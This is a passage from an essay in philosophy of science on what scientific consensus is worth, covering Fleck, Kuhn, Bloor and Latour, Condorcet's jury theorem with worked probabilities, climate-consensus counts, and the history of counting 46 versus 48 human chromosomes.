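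Williamson also described a way out in 1982. In intuitionistic logic, which is stricter than the usual kind, refuting the denial of a claim isn't enough to prove the claim. Line 9 of the proof still follows, but line 10 doesn't. In this logic, a defender can consistently say both that there are no unknown truths and that not all truths are known.

Line 9 has bad consequences even in the stricter logic. It implies that if nobody ever knows that p, then p is not so. If nobody ever knows whether the number of coppers was odd, it follows both that it wasn't odd and that it isn't the case that it wasn't odd. These results contradict each other, so the defender has to deny that any question goes forever undecided. The defender can again say instead that not all questions get decided, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers don't find an appeal to intuitionistic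 logic enough on its own. Michael Dummett was among the exceptions.

Neil Tennant's simpler reply restricts line 1 to truths that someone could know without contradiction, which blocks the step to line 3. Critics complain that the only reason for the restriction is to escape the proof. Even so, it shows that the proof does limited damage, because the truth that Fitch proves unknowable is a peculiar one about our own ignorance. I think the purse is a more serious problem for a theory of truth as ideal agreement, since the number of coins in it is an ordinary fact. Peirce, as Misak reads him, escapes the proof because he never asserts line 1.

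### Fleck, Kuhn and Rorty on communities

No one has reached the end of inquiry, so people who study how science works tend to look at the agreement scientists actually reach. Ludwik Fleck, a Polish physician and microbiologist, did this in *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935). His main case was the Wassermann reaction, a blood test for syphilis. In the first experiments, it detected perhaps 15 to 20% of cases. Laboratories then spent years adjusting the reagents and procedures until it detected 70 to 90%. Meanwhile, the reasoning behind the test turned out to be mistaken, since extracts of healthy organs worked as well as extracts of syphilitic ones.

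Fleck concluded that the link between the Wassermann reaction and syphilis was the work of a thought collective, his term for a community whose training shapes what its members can see. He didn't think members could see whatever they liked, and he described a fact as something that resists arbitrary thinking. He also rejected the idea that one thought can be true for A and false for B, saying that if A and B belong to different collectives, they don't have the same thought.

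Fleck's view is more careful than Protagoras's, but it makes it hard to say how one collective could correct another. Fleck also concluded more from the Wassermann case than it supports. The laboratories made the test reliable by changing the procedure until its results matched what doctors knew about the patients, but this didn't change which patients had syphilis.

Thomas Kuhn, an American historian of science who had read Fleck, became much more famous for similar ideas. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of model achievements and standards, and occasionally replace it with another. He wrote that in choosing between paradigms there is "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community". He also said that scientists work in a different world after such a change. On the relativist reading,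 these claims mean that assent makes a theory true, and that Aristotle's physics was true in Aristotle's world.

Kuhn rejected that reading. He began his sentence about a different world by granting that the world does not change with the paradigm. He later named five standards that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Two scientists can weigh them differently and both be reasonable, which is why the community has to decide. His remark about assent concerns how theories win acceptance. In a 1969 postscript he called himself a believer in scientific progress, because later theories solve more puzzles than earlier ones. But he saw no sense in saying that they come closer to what is "really there", so he didn't simply defend common sense either.

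Richard Rorty went further than Kuhn. In 1979 he described truth as roughly what our peers will let us get away with saying. He later allowed that "justified but perhaps not true" is a useful warning, which he took to mean that "somebody may come up with a better idea". He also granted that once we describe something as a dinosaur, our descriptions have no causal influence on what it was like. But he denied that it was any particular way apart from all descriptions.

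Boghossian's regress is one problem for Rorty's view. Another is that the view has trouble explaining what makes one idea better than another. The biologists who counted 46 human chromosomes had a better idea than those who counted 48, and the obvious reason is that there are 46. Rorty can say only that the new count suits our present standards of counting. That is true, but we adopted those standards to find out how many chromosomes there were.

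### Bloor's symmetry principle

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sociologists inspired by Kuhn, among them Barry Barnes, Steven Shapin and Harry Collins, argued that social factors such as professional interests and political ideologies determine scientific judgment. Barnes and Shapin worked in Edinburgh with David Bloor, who called their approach the Strong Programme. In 1991, Kuhn called it "an example of deconstruction gone mad".

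Freedman (2005) lists the programme's four tenets as causality (sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs), impartiality (they should study true and false beliefs alike), symmetry (they should explain both by the same types of cause) and reflexivity (they should apply the same treatment to sociology itself). Symmetry caused most of the controversy. Historians used to explain false beliefs by prejudice or ambition and true ones simply by the facts, but Bloor wanted causes for both.

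Bloor's critics took this to mean that all beliefs are equally valid. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), he called that thesis a fantasy of his critics. He said symmetry requires equal *curiosity* about true and false beliefs, which presupposes that some beliefs are true and others false. He called "true for you but not for me" an appalling thing to say. He also rejected idealism, the view that the material world has little to do with what scientists conclude, and said people accused him of it because they confused him with Collins.

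The chromosome counts show that symmetry can be a sensible rule of method. To explain why biologists first counted 48 and later counted 46, a historian would look each time at how they prepared the cells, how the chromosomes clumped together and what number the observers expected. The same 46 chromosomes lay under the microscope both times and helped to cause both beliefs. Although the historian explains both counts in the same way, the explanation shows that the later one was more reliable because the chromosomes lay further apart.

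Bloor still calls himself a relativist, but in a fairly mild sense. He denies that science has any absolute knowledge, by which he means knowledge that is true without qualification, certain and fixed forever. His argument is mostly about certainty, and a claim can be true without being certain. One can agree that scientists are never certain and often revise their theories, and still hold that the claim about 46 chromosomes is true without qualification.

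He does think that agreement creates some facts. In *The Pendulum as a Social Institution*, an essay on Kuhn, he asks what makes a metal disc a coin. When he calls it a coin, he is referring to other people's references to it as a coin, and they are doing the same, so the whole system refers to nothing beyond itself. He extends this account to other words for social reality. It is close to Searle's account of money, and in both, the physical properties of the metal don't depend on agreement.

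### A hormone and a pharaoh

The French philosopher Bruno Latour knew almost nothing about science when he arrived at the Salk Institute in San Diego in October 1975. He watched its endocrinologists at work for nearly two years and then wrote a book about them with the sociologist Steve Woolgar. Much of it concerns TRF, a substance from the brain that prompts the pituitary gland to release a hormone. Chemists had argued about its structure for years. At the end of 1969, the groups led by Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally announced that it was a chain of three amino acids. Nobody could raise further objections, and other laboratories ordered the synthetic version.

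Latour and Woolgar traced how a statement comes to be accepted as fact. At first, people attach to it the names of those who made it and the methods they used. As objections fail, people drop these qualifications. Eventually they distinguish the statement from an object it describes, and then cite the object as the reason for the statement. For example, they say that TRF has a particular structure because that is how TRF really is. Latour and Woolgar concluded that the "out-there-ness" of a fact is "the consequence of scientific work rather than its cause".

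They had a reasonable point about explanation. In 1968 nobody could settle the dispute by appealing to the real structure of TRF, because that was what the chemists were disputing. A historian who says the chemists agreed because they were right has left out how they discovered the structure.

But the conclusion depends on two senses of the word "fact". A fact can be a statement that a community accepts or the state of affairs that the statement describes. The chemists made the structure of TRF a fact in the first sense in 1969. In the second sense, the fact is that the molecules are built in a certain way. Latour and Woolgar watched people produce accepted statements, but nothing they saw shows that people also produced the molecules' structure. The extracts were setting off responses in the laboratory's tests long before anyone knew the structure, and the chemists couldn't have purified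 the substance without those responses.

Latour and Woolgar said they did not mean to deny reality, and they even allowed that TRF might turn out to be an artefact of the laboratory. It is hard to see what this could mean unless a statement that everyone accepts can be false. They could reply that "turning out to be an artefact" just means that scientists will change their minds, but then they face the argument from error.

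Latour took the idea furthest in discussing the mummy of Ramses II, which was brought to Paris in 1976 and examined by specialists. *On the Partial Existence of Existing and Nonexisting Objects* accepts, for the sake of argument, their verdict that the king died of tuberculosis. Latour then asks how anyone in ancient Egypt could die of a bacillus that Robert Koch discovered in 1882. He says this should strike us as an anachronism, like death by machine gun or a Wall Street crash.

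People who mock the example tend to leave out the rest of Latour's argument. He rejects the answer that we may say only how scientists in 1976 interpreted the death. He also rejects the answer that the bacillus was simply at work all along and the doctors uncovered it. He says we can extend the bacillus into the past, but only through work in the present, with X-rays, surgeons and a hospital. The bacillus has been there all along, he writes, but "only *after*" the flight to Paris. In his diagram, each year keeps growing as later years add to it, so there is an 1864 of 1864, an 1864 of 1865 and so on. He insists that this involves no backward causation.

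The machine gun is a poor comparison, because guns need factories and bacteria don't. The larger difficulty is that something deformed the king's spine while he was alive. If a bacillus did this, it was in his body more than 3,000 years before the flight. Either the work in Paris put it there, which would be the backward causation that Latour rules out, or the work changed only what people could prove and say about the king's death. His diagram makes good sense as a history of descriptions of the year 1864. Latour would refuse to choose between these two accounts of the Paris work, since he wants to replace existing and not existing with "relative existence", but he keeps returning to proof in his own argument. He says the elements that can't travel back to ancient Egypt are those "necessary to prove" the disease.

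Even sociologists of science objected. Bloor and Latour quarrelled in print in 1999, a dispute that Kochan's *Finitude, Humility, and the Bloor-Latour Debate* calls a dramatic dust-up. When Briatte asked Bloor how Latour had affected the Strong Programme, Bloor answered "adversely".

### Latour's second thoughts

In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, Latour (2004) described reading in the *New York Times* about Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist who seemed to admit that the scientific debate on global warming was closing against his side, but who advised Republicans to go on making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". Latour recognised that he had also emphasised scientific uncertainty in his own work. He had meant to free the public from facts that scientists had declared settled too early, and he now worried that other people were using similar arguments against evidence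 that he thought could save lives. He wondered why he found it so painful to call global warming a plain fact.

Latour did not fully retract his views. He said he was not trying to reverse course and had no plans to stop being a constructivist. But he admitted he had been wrong to think that the only effective way to criticise facts was to move away from them, towards the conditions that made them possible. He now wanted to get closer to them. In a 2017 interview with *Science*, reproduced on an Ohio State University page, *Latour's "new mission"* (2017), he said that he had never been antiscience, but that it had felt good "to put scientists down a little".

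His later position is easier to accept. The Long Now Foundation's *Bruno Latour Mounts a Defense of Science* quotes him as saying that facts stay robust only with the support of a common culture, trustworthy institutions and more or less reliable media. The foundation concludes that whether people believe a statement depends much less on its truth than on who makes it and how. That could well be right about belief, and the claim assumes that a statement can be true when hardly anyone believes it.

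## Consensus measured by counting expert opinion

If a statement can be true when hardly anyone believes it, then the number of people who believe it is at most evidence that it is true. Defenders of the counting model think this number is often the best evidence an outsider can get. A patient or government minister who has to act on a scientific claim soon doesn't have time to read the literature, and would probably misjudge it if they tried, but they can find out how many specialists accept the claim. Each specialist knows part of the evidence at first hand, so together their opinions draw on more of it than any one reader could get through.

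An outsider who evaluates the evidence directly instead of counting expert opinions is still trusting their own judgement, and they usually have less training than the experts they overrule. Groups can also be surprisingly accurate. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton examined 787 guesses at the dressed weight of an ox from a competition at a Plymouth livestock show. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

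### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for counting opinions. He considered a group that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Suppose each member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their judgements are independent, so one member's being right doesn't change the chance that another is. Then a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (for groups with an odd number of members, which avoids ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

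With three judges who are each right with probability 0.6, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, already better than any one judge. For n judges, each right with probability p, the general formula is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

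where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. At p = 0.6, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. In a large group the share of correct votes settles close to 60%, which is safely more than half.

If each judge is right with probability 0.4, the share of correct judges settles close to 40% instead. The majority in a group of 11 is then right about 25% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 2%. So a large vote is reassuring only if there is already reason to think the voters are right more than half the time on this kind of question.

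Enlarging a group can make it less reliable if the new members are worse than the old ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). A single specialist who is right 80% of the time is more likely to be right than a majority of 11 judges who are each right 60% of the time, but less likely than a majority of 101.

Under Condorcet's assumptions, the strength of a majority's evidence depends on its margin in votes, not its percentage. Suppose both answers were equally likely at the start, and each judge has a 60% chance of being right whichever answer is correct. Each vote then multiplies the odds on its side by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and opposing votes cancel out. A vote of 10 to 0 gives odds of about 58 to 1, and so does a vote of 55 to 45. A vote of 5,050 to 4,950 would give odds of about 400 million billion to one. Nobody should be that confident because of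 a 50.5% majority, and the error comes from assuming that the judges vote independently.

### Judges who share a method

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that judges who vote in secret and never talk to each other can still fail to be independent, because their votes can have common causes. They may have read the same misleading report, learned the same faulty technique, or sat in the same hot room. One judge's error is then a reason to expect errors from the rest.

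Suppose all the judges rely on one method, which is sound with probability 0.8. Each judge is right with probability 0.65 if the method is sound and 0.4 if it is misleading. Apart from sharing the method, they judge independently. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.6, so you couldn't tell these judges from Condorcet's by checking any one judge's record.

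A majority vote of 101 experts is right 99.9% of the time if the method is sound, but only about 2% of the time if it is misleading. The overall probability that the majority is right is 0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.021, or about 0.80.

| Number of judges | Majority right, independent judges | Majority right, shared method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 80.3% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

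The last column peaks at 80.5%, with 67 judges, and then falls towards 80%. A small group sometimes reaches the right answer by luck even when its method is misleading, but a very large group almost never does. Adding judges can't raise the majority's chance of being right much above 80%, because that is the chance that their shared method is sound.

Different methods would help more. If three large groups use unrelated methods, each sound with probability 0.8, and each group casts one vote, at least two of the three will have a sound method about 90% of the time.

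Discussion gives each judge access to the others' evidence, which should make each judge more reliable, but it also makes their errors more alike. In the extreme case, everyone copies one respected colleague, and a hundred votes provide no more evidence than that colleague's opinion alone.

### Averaging by mutual respect

A vote ignores how confident each expert is and how much the experts trust one another. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner set out a procedure that uses both in a 1981 book. Each expert states a probability for the claim and divides a total weight of 1 among the group's members, including themselves, according to how much they respect each member's judgement. Each expert then replaces their probability with the average of the group's probabilities, using the weights they assigned. They repeat this with the same weights until the probabilities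 stop changing.

Suppose three geologists estimate the probability that a volcano will erupt this year. Anna says 0.9, Ben 0.5 and Carla 0.1. Anna gives herself a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. Ben gives Anna 0.4, himself 0.4 and Carla 0.2. Carla gives Anna 0.4, Ben 0.2 and herself 0.4.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| After round 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
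| After round 2 | 0.612 | 0.596 | 0.580 |
| After round 3 | 0.602 | 0.599 | 0.596 |

Anna's first new figure, for example, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. The three converge on 0.6 rather than the plain average of 0.5, because with these weights Anna's opinion counts for one half in the long run and the other two for a quarter each.

Lehrer thought reasonable people are committed to this. If Carla gives Anna's judgement some weight and still refuses to revise her own, she is treating Anna's judgement as worthless. The procedure can fail to produce agreement if respect doesn't connect the whole group. For example, two camps that give each other zero weight will each settle on their own number.

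But the geologists have learned nothing about the volcano. Perhaps Carla said 0.1 because she alone had seen this week's instrument readings. In that case the others should ask for the readings, and averaging hides the need to ask. Or perhaps Anna and Ben relied on the same old survey, which the procedure then counts twice. The friends at dinner have a similar problem. If seven of them say the last train leaves at 11:40, one says 11:10 and all eight respect each other equally, they will converge on 11:36, which is wrong if either original answer is right.

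Martini and colleagues (2013) conclude that the model has serious shortcomings for disagreements about facts but works much better for those about preferences or values. That seems right, since a committee dividing a budget between two good causes may want a compromise.

### Vickers's 95% threshold

The philosopher Peter Vickers, at Durham University, wants a much stricter count. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), he proposes that a claim will last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a "scientific fact" and their community is large, international and diverse. He says nobody has ever overturned a claim that met these conditions, although scientists have had enormous opportunity. In an article for a general audience, he adds that the scientists must be willing to state the claim without caveats or hedging.

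Vickers's conditions address both weaknesses in Condorcet's argument. Requiring scientists to say "fact" screens out claims that most of them merely find likely, and a diverse community is less likely to share one misleading method. The philosopher Boaz Miller also makes diversity a condition for trusting a consensus. Vickers thinks that a community like this reaches 95% only when there is a huge mass of evidence, more than any individual could work through in a lifetime. He therefore treats the percentage as a gauge of evidence that outsiders can't inspect, and doesn't think the head count itself supports a claim.

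The historical claim is hard to check because nobody surveyed the scientists of the past. In 1878 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote that there could be "no doubt" that a material substance, the ether, filled the space between the stars. Most of his colleagues probably agreed, and physicists later abandoned the ether. Vickers could fairly answer that the physicists of 1878 were few and mostly European. But he puts a number only on the share of scientists who must agree, not on how "large" or "diverse" the community must be. A defender can therefore disqualify any overturned consensus afterwards, which makes the perfect record less impressive.

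The criterion also needs surveys that hardly existed when Vickers proposed it. He has been building a network to run them. Coda Story reports that an early trial asked scientists about the colour of grass. Some argued that colour is an objective property of grass and others that only the light exists physically, so the answers were nearly useless as data, though the response rate was encouraging.

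The next attempt used a plainer statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes how coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed the statement to 20,085 scientists in June 2023. They received 6,807 answers, a response rate of 34%, which is good for a survey of busy people but leaves two-thirds of the opinions unknown. More than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part in the 2024 to 2027 phase, according to Durham University's *Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation*. This work can establish which claims pass the threshold today, but only later scientists can find out whether those claims last.

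### Counting papers and people on climate change

Researchers have counted agreement on human-caused climate change more often than on any other scientific question. The historian Naomi Oreskes published the best-known early count in *Science* in 2004. She searched a database for "global climate change" and checked 928 journal abstracts from 1993 to 2003 against the view that human greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the recent warming. Three-quarters accepted that view explicitly or implicitly, a quarter dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position, and none rejected it. The anthropologist Benny Peiser said he had found 34 abstracts that rejected or doubted it, but he later withdrew most of that claim.

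A better criticism is that Oreskes included papers that accepted the consensus position only implicitly, such as those on the effects of warming and on ways to limit it. A biologist who studies how warming affects a forest usually hasn't tested what causes the warming. Such papers are good evidence that a community accepts a claim, but much weaker evidence that many people have independently checked it and found it correct.

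John Cook and colleagues enlarged the count in 2013 to 11,944 abstracts and reported that 97.1% of those that took a position endorsed human-caused warming. Critics pointed out that 66.4% took no position, so only about a third of all the abstracts endorsed it. Cook's team answered that scientists rarely restate what their readers take for granted, and asked authors to rate their own full papers. By those ratings, only 35.5% of the papers took no position, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. This is a fairly good reply because it relies on the authors' judgments of their own papers instead of a guess about why abstracts took no position, though only a minority of the authors contacted responded.

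Other critics objected to the way the claim was defined. Very few of the abstracts stated explicitly that humans had caused more than half of the warming, and many said only that humans contribute to it. Readers need to know the exact claim to interpret a percentage of agreement.

Surveys of people avoid some of these problems. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman reported on a survey of 3,146 earth scientists, about 31% of those they had invited. Asked whether human activity was a "significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures, 82% said yes. Among the specialists who mostly published on climate, 75 of 77 said yes, or 97%. The sample of 77 is small, as critics complain, but the choice of whom to count made a larger difference. Anyone who prefers the higher percentage has to argue that climate specialists are better judges of this question than other earth scientists,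 which is plausible, but a count can't establish it.

In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues reported only four sceptical papers in a random sample of 3,000 published since 2012, and put agreement in the literature above 99%. Counts using different methods have thus found overwhelming agreement among the specialists, which refutes the rumour that they are evenly split. The papers counted are not independent confirmations of the warming itself, since thousands of them draw on the same few temperature records.

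### The NIH consensus conferences

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried to produce consensus instead of measuring it. Jacoby's *Consensus Development at NIH* traces the idea to the Science Court, a proposal from the same period to have scientific judges settle factual disputes. From 1977 the NIH held conferences on contested medical questions. Specialists presented the evidence in public over a day and a half to a panel of about a dozen people, chosen for having no stake in the outcome. The panel then drafted a statement, often working through the night, and presented it the next morning.

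The NIH held these conferences when there was already "a strong body of evidence" that doctors had not yet put into practice. One of them, in 1994, endorsed antibiotics for stomach ulcers. Critics disliked the overnight deadline, which favoured vague wording that everyone could sign, and the exclusion of people with known views, who often knew the most. Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues checked hospital records in 1987 and found that the conferences had mostly failed to change what doctors did.

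The NIH retired the programme in 2013, after more than 160 statements. NIH's *Consensus Development Program* notes that few other organisations were reviewing medical evidence when the programme began. Each statement recorded the agreement of one small panel that had listened to the same speakers, so the panel's unanimity counted for far less than a dozen separate expert judgements. The programme was better suited to informing doctors about existing evidence than to producing new evidence.

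### From 48 chromosomes to 46

The history of counting human chromosomes shows what happens when many agreeing observers share a method. In 1912 the Belgian Hans de Winiwarter counted 47 in men and 48 in women. The American zoologist Theophilus Painter then examined testicular tissue from patients at a psychiatric hospital. *The Y-chromosome in mammals* (Painter, 1921) reports counts from 45 to 48, but only 46 in the clearest cells. Painter also found the Y chromosome, which Winiwarter had missed. Including it would have raised Winiwarter's count for men to 48. By 1923 Painter had settled on 48 for both sexes, although his best cells still showed 46.

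At least 40 studies over the next 33 years confirmed the number, according to Ferguson-Smith's *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (2015). In 1952 Leo Sachs reaffirmed it, remarking that "application of the correct technique has given the correct chromosome number".

The technique was the problem. Painter's generation soaked tissue in wax and cut it into thin slices. The chromosomes lay in a dark, overlapping clump, and the blade could cut one in two or leave part of the set in the next slice, so observers had to decide what to count as a chromosome. Martin and Lynch (2009), in *Counting Things and People*, describe how this let observers reconcile awkward cells with the number they expected. When Painter saw 50 pieces in one cell, he explained that the blade had probably cut some chromosomes in half. He may well have been right about that cell, but an observer who looks for such explanations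 only when the count isn't 48 will get 48 too often. Carr (2020), in *Painter karyotype*, suggests a more specific cause, that a narrow point in one pair of chromosomes made it look like two pairs joined end to end.

Better preparations didn't correct the number at once. Around 1952, after someone washed his cells in the wrong solution, T. C. Hsu discovered that a dilute salt solution makes the chromosomes in a cell spread apart. Even so, he counted 48 in 91 of 124 spleen cells and 46 in only 11. One of his photographs, published in a book the next year, shows 46 chromosomes.

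Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan improved on Hsu's method in Lund, Sweden. They cultured lung cells from four human embryos and added colchicine, a drug that stops cells mid-division, when the chromosomes are compact. They shortened the bath in dilute solution to a minute or two, because a longer one blurred the outlines. They then gently pressed the cells flat, so that the chromosomes lay in one plane without being sliced. Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, reported 46 chromosomes in 261 of 265 cells. They had expected 48 and called the result "very unexpected".

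Tjio and Levan had counted 46 chromosomes in lung cells, but those cells might have been unusual. They wanted someone to check the cells that produce sperm before they declared 46 the human number. Charles Ford and John Hamerton did so within the year and found 23 pairs. Hsu and a colleague published a correction in 1957.

Tjio and Levan's paper also helps explain the earlier agreement. Some scientists had already seen 46 chromosomes, but a count of published opinion would have missed all of them. After Tjio and Levan had reached their conclusion, Eva Hansen-Melander told them that she and two colleagues had been studying liver cells from human embryos the previous spring. They had repeatedly counted 46, and had stopped work because they couldn't find all 48. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* reports that several scientists had seen 46 and assumed that their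 technique was at fault.

So the forty confirmations were much weaker evidence than they seemed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 48 and 46 were equally likely at the start. Suppose also that there was a one-in-five chance that the sliced tissue and the expected answer would together lead every laboratory to report 48 whatever the cells contained, and that otherwise every laboratory would count correctly. The first report of 48 then raises the odds on 48 to 5 to 1. The other 39 don't change the odds, because a misleading method would have produced those reports too. A single report of 48 from a second technique, with its own independent one-in-five chance of leading every laboratory to report 48, would have raised the odds to 25 to 1.

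Vickers could say that the community of chromosome counters before 1956 was too small to meet his conditions, and he would probably be right. But a textbook reader in 1950 would have found every authority in agreement and had no easy way of knowing how few methods they relied on.

Martin and Lynch note that ambiguous slides can be made to fit 46 as easily as 48. Tjio and Levan did set aside damaged cells with too few chromosomes and explain away a few that seemed to have 47 or 48. But 46 was not the number they had expected, and they had hundreds of clear cells that needed no explaining away. Technicians have since learned to arrange the chromosomes in matching pairs and identify each one, which Martin and Lynch compare to taking attendance instead of counting a crowd. A technician can now tell which chromosome is missing or extra, and can recognise Down syndrome from a third copy of number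 21 instead of suspecting a miscount.

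## Consensus judged by the weight of evidence

On the evidential model, biologists were right to stop accepting 48 as the number of human chromosomes after Tjio and Levan's paper, because its evidence was better. If they had gone by the number of studies supporting each figure, they would have kept 48.

### One black swan

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper argued on logical grounds that scientists can never prove a general theory. They can only draw predictions from it that might fail, and give it up if they do. Observing white swans can't prove that all swans are white, however many are observed, because the next one might be black. A single black swan would disprove the theory, regardless of how many ornithologists accepted it.

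A report of a black swan can be wrong, however, since the bird may have been a goose or a white swan covered in oil. Popper admitted that scientists have to decide which observation reports to accept, and compared the decision to a jury's verdict. Acceptance therefore plays a part even in his account, although anyone who doubts the report can look for the bird.

The philosopher Michael Strevens attributes the success of science to a rule about how scientists argue. In *The Iron Rule of Explanation*, a chapter of his book *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), he describes science as a game with fixed legal moves, like chess. The rule requires scientists to try to settle their disputes by empirical tests, so they can't support a hypothesis by pointing out that most physicists agree with it. An experiment or measurement tests two hypotheses if one of them, together with its supporting assumptions,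 can explain a possible outcome that the other can't.

The rule excludes even reasons that scientists find convincing. Strevens's example in *The Supremacy of Observation* is William Whewell, the Cambridge scholar who coined the word "scientist". Whewell believed that God had repeatedly created new species during the Earth's history, yet in 1837 he insisted that geologists should argue only from rocks and fossils. According to Strevens, the rule governs journals and conference proceedings but not private thought. A chemist may believe a claim because her colleagues do, but her paper has to contain evidence, which readers can use without sharing her opinions.

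*Strevens on scientific explanation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that scientists could learn from experience how powerful empirical evidence is without banning everything else. Mathematicians reliably find truths by proof. This is a fair objection to making the rule absolute, but it doesn't support counting opinions, since a proof is also an argument.

### How far one result should move a consensus

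Strevens's rule covers what scientists should argue with, but not how much they should change their minds. Many philosophers use Bayes's rule for that. LessWrong's *Bayes' rule* gives the simplest form, in which the odds on a claim after a new result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if its rival is.

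Suppose pharmacologists accept that a common drug has no effect on blood pressure, and the odds that they are right are 99 to 1. A new trial then finds that the drug raises blood pressure. If this result is 20 times as probable under the rival hypothesis as under the consensus, the odds fall to 99 to 20, and the consensus is still 83% probable. The team that ran the trial has good reason to be excited, although their colleagues can reasonably remain unconvinced. If the result were 1,000 times as probable under the rival hypothesis, the odds would fall to 99 to 1,000, and the consensus would be only 9% probable.

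A ratio of 1,000 is correct only if nothing went wrong with the trial. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the supplier mislabelled the pills and sent another drug, one that does raise blood pressure. Then the result had at least a 2% chance of occurring even if the consensus is true. The result can be at most 100% probable under the rival hypothesis, so the ratio can't exceed 100/2, or 50. With that ratio, the probability that the consensus is true is still 66%. Enrolling ten times as many patients would reduce the probability of a chance fluctuation but not of mislabelled pills.

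A second team then buys pills from another supplier, with an independent 2% risk of a mix-up, and gets the same result. The odds fall by another factor of 50, to 99:2,500, so the consensus is now about 4% likely to be right.

But if the second team uses leftover pills from the first trial, its result doesn't change the probability that the consensus is true. The second trial will find a rise if the consensus is false, but also if it is true, because the wrong pills that produced the first result will produce it again. The result is equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If there is an even chance that both teams' pills came from the same batch, the second result lowers the probability of the consensus only to about 50%.

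Scientists put special trust in a phenomenon that shows up in several kinds of experiment. Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, groups this with the agreement of several witnesses. In both cases, the extra support depends on whether a single fault could have affected all the experiments or all the witnesses.

### When evidence makes opinion redundant

Suppose a hundred pharmacologists read the report of the first trial, and each lowers their probability for the consensus to 66%. An outsider who treated them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence would conclude that the consensus was almost certainly false. That would be the same mistake as counting the leftover pills twice. Having a hundred readers may make it less likely that the report contains an arithmetic error, but they are all relying on the same trial.

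Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, explained the general principle in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a 2007 blog post. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who hears only the claims should trust the geologist far more. But if both then give equally good, full technical arguments whose references check out, the listener should trust the geologist at most slightly more. Someone who already knows both speakers' credentials, however, can still learn a lot from their arguments.

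Yudkowsky explains this with a chain of causes. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. An outsider who sees only that experts believe the claim can reason backwards to the arguments, and from the arguments to the truth. Once the outsider knows the arguments, the experts' belief adds nothing:

P(claim is true | arguments, expert belief) = P(claim is true | arguments).

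In his analogy, a garden sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while the sprinkler is on, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise it to 90%, and knowing that it is night then makes no difference.

The equation holds only if the arguments are the only link between the truth and the experts' opinions, and if the outsider can assess them. Yudkowsky grants that a technical argument is just impressive noise to someone who can't follow it, so that person still has to rely on authority. He also allows experts a small advantage even when the reader can follow the argument, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence it leaves out and may judge a doubtful step by intuitions acquired over thirty years.

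Experts' opinions are also informative when they have seen evidence that they haven't published, but it is usually better to ask for the evidence. By 1955, Eva Hansen-Melander's group had counted 46 human chromosomes, but they would presumably have said that humans have 48 if asked for their opinion instead of their count.

So under the evidential model, a patient or a minister can still heed experts. Their agreement is a sign of how strong the evidence is, as it is for Vickers, and it matters much less once somebody competent has examined the evidence itself.

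### Which assumption to blame

The pharmacologists' prediction that blood pressure wouldn't rise depended both on their theory and on the assumptions that the pills contained the right drug and that the monitors worked. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, argued early in the twentieth century that physicists always test a theory together with such assumptions. When a prediction fails, they learn that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

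One of Duhem's examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, was Léon Foucault's test of the nature of light. The theory that light consists of fast particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Foucault's result favoured the wave theory. Duhem argued that it refuted the particle theory only in combination with Newton's assumptions about how matter acts on the particles, and that physicists could have revised those assumptions if they had thought it worth the trouble.

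Astronomers have been both right and wrong about why a prediction failed. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they questioned the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but it did not exist. The error was in Newton's theory, and physicists could not explain Mercury's orbit until Einstein replaced the theory.

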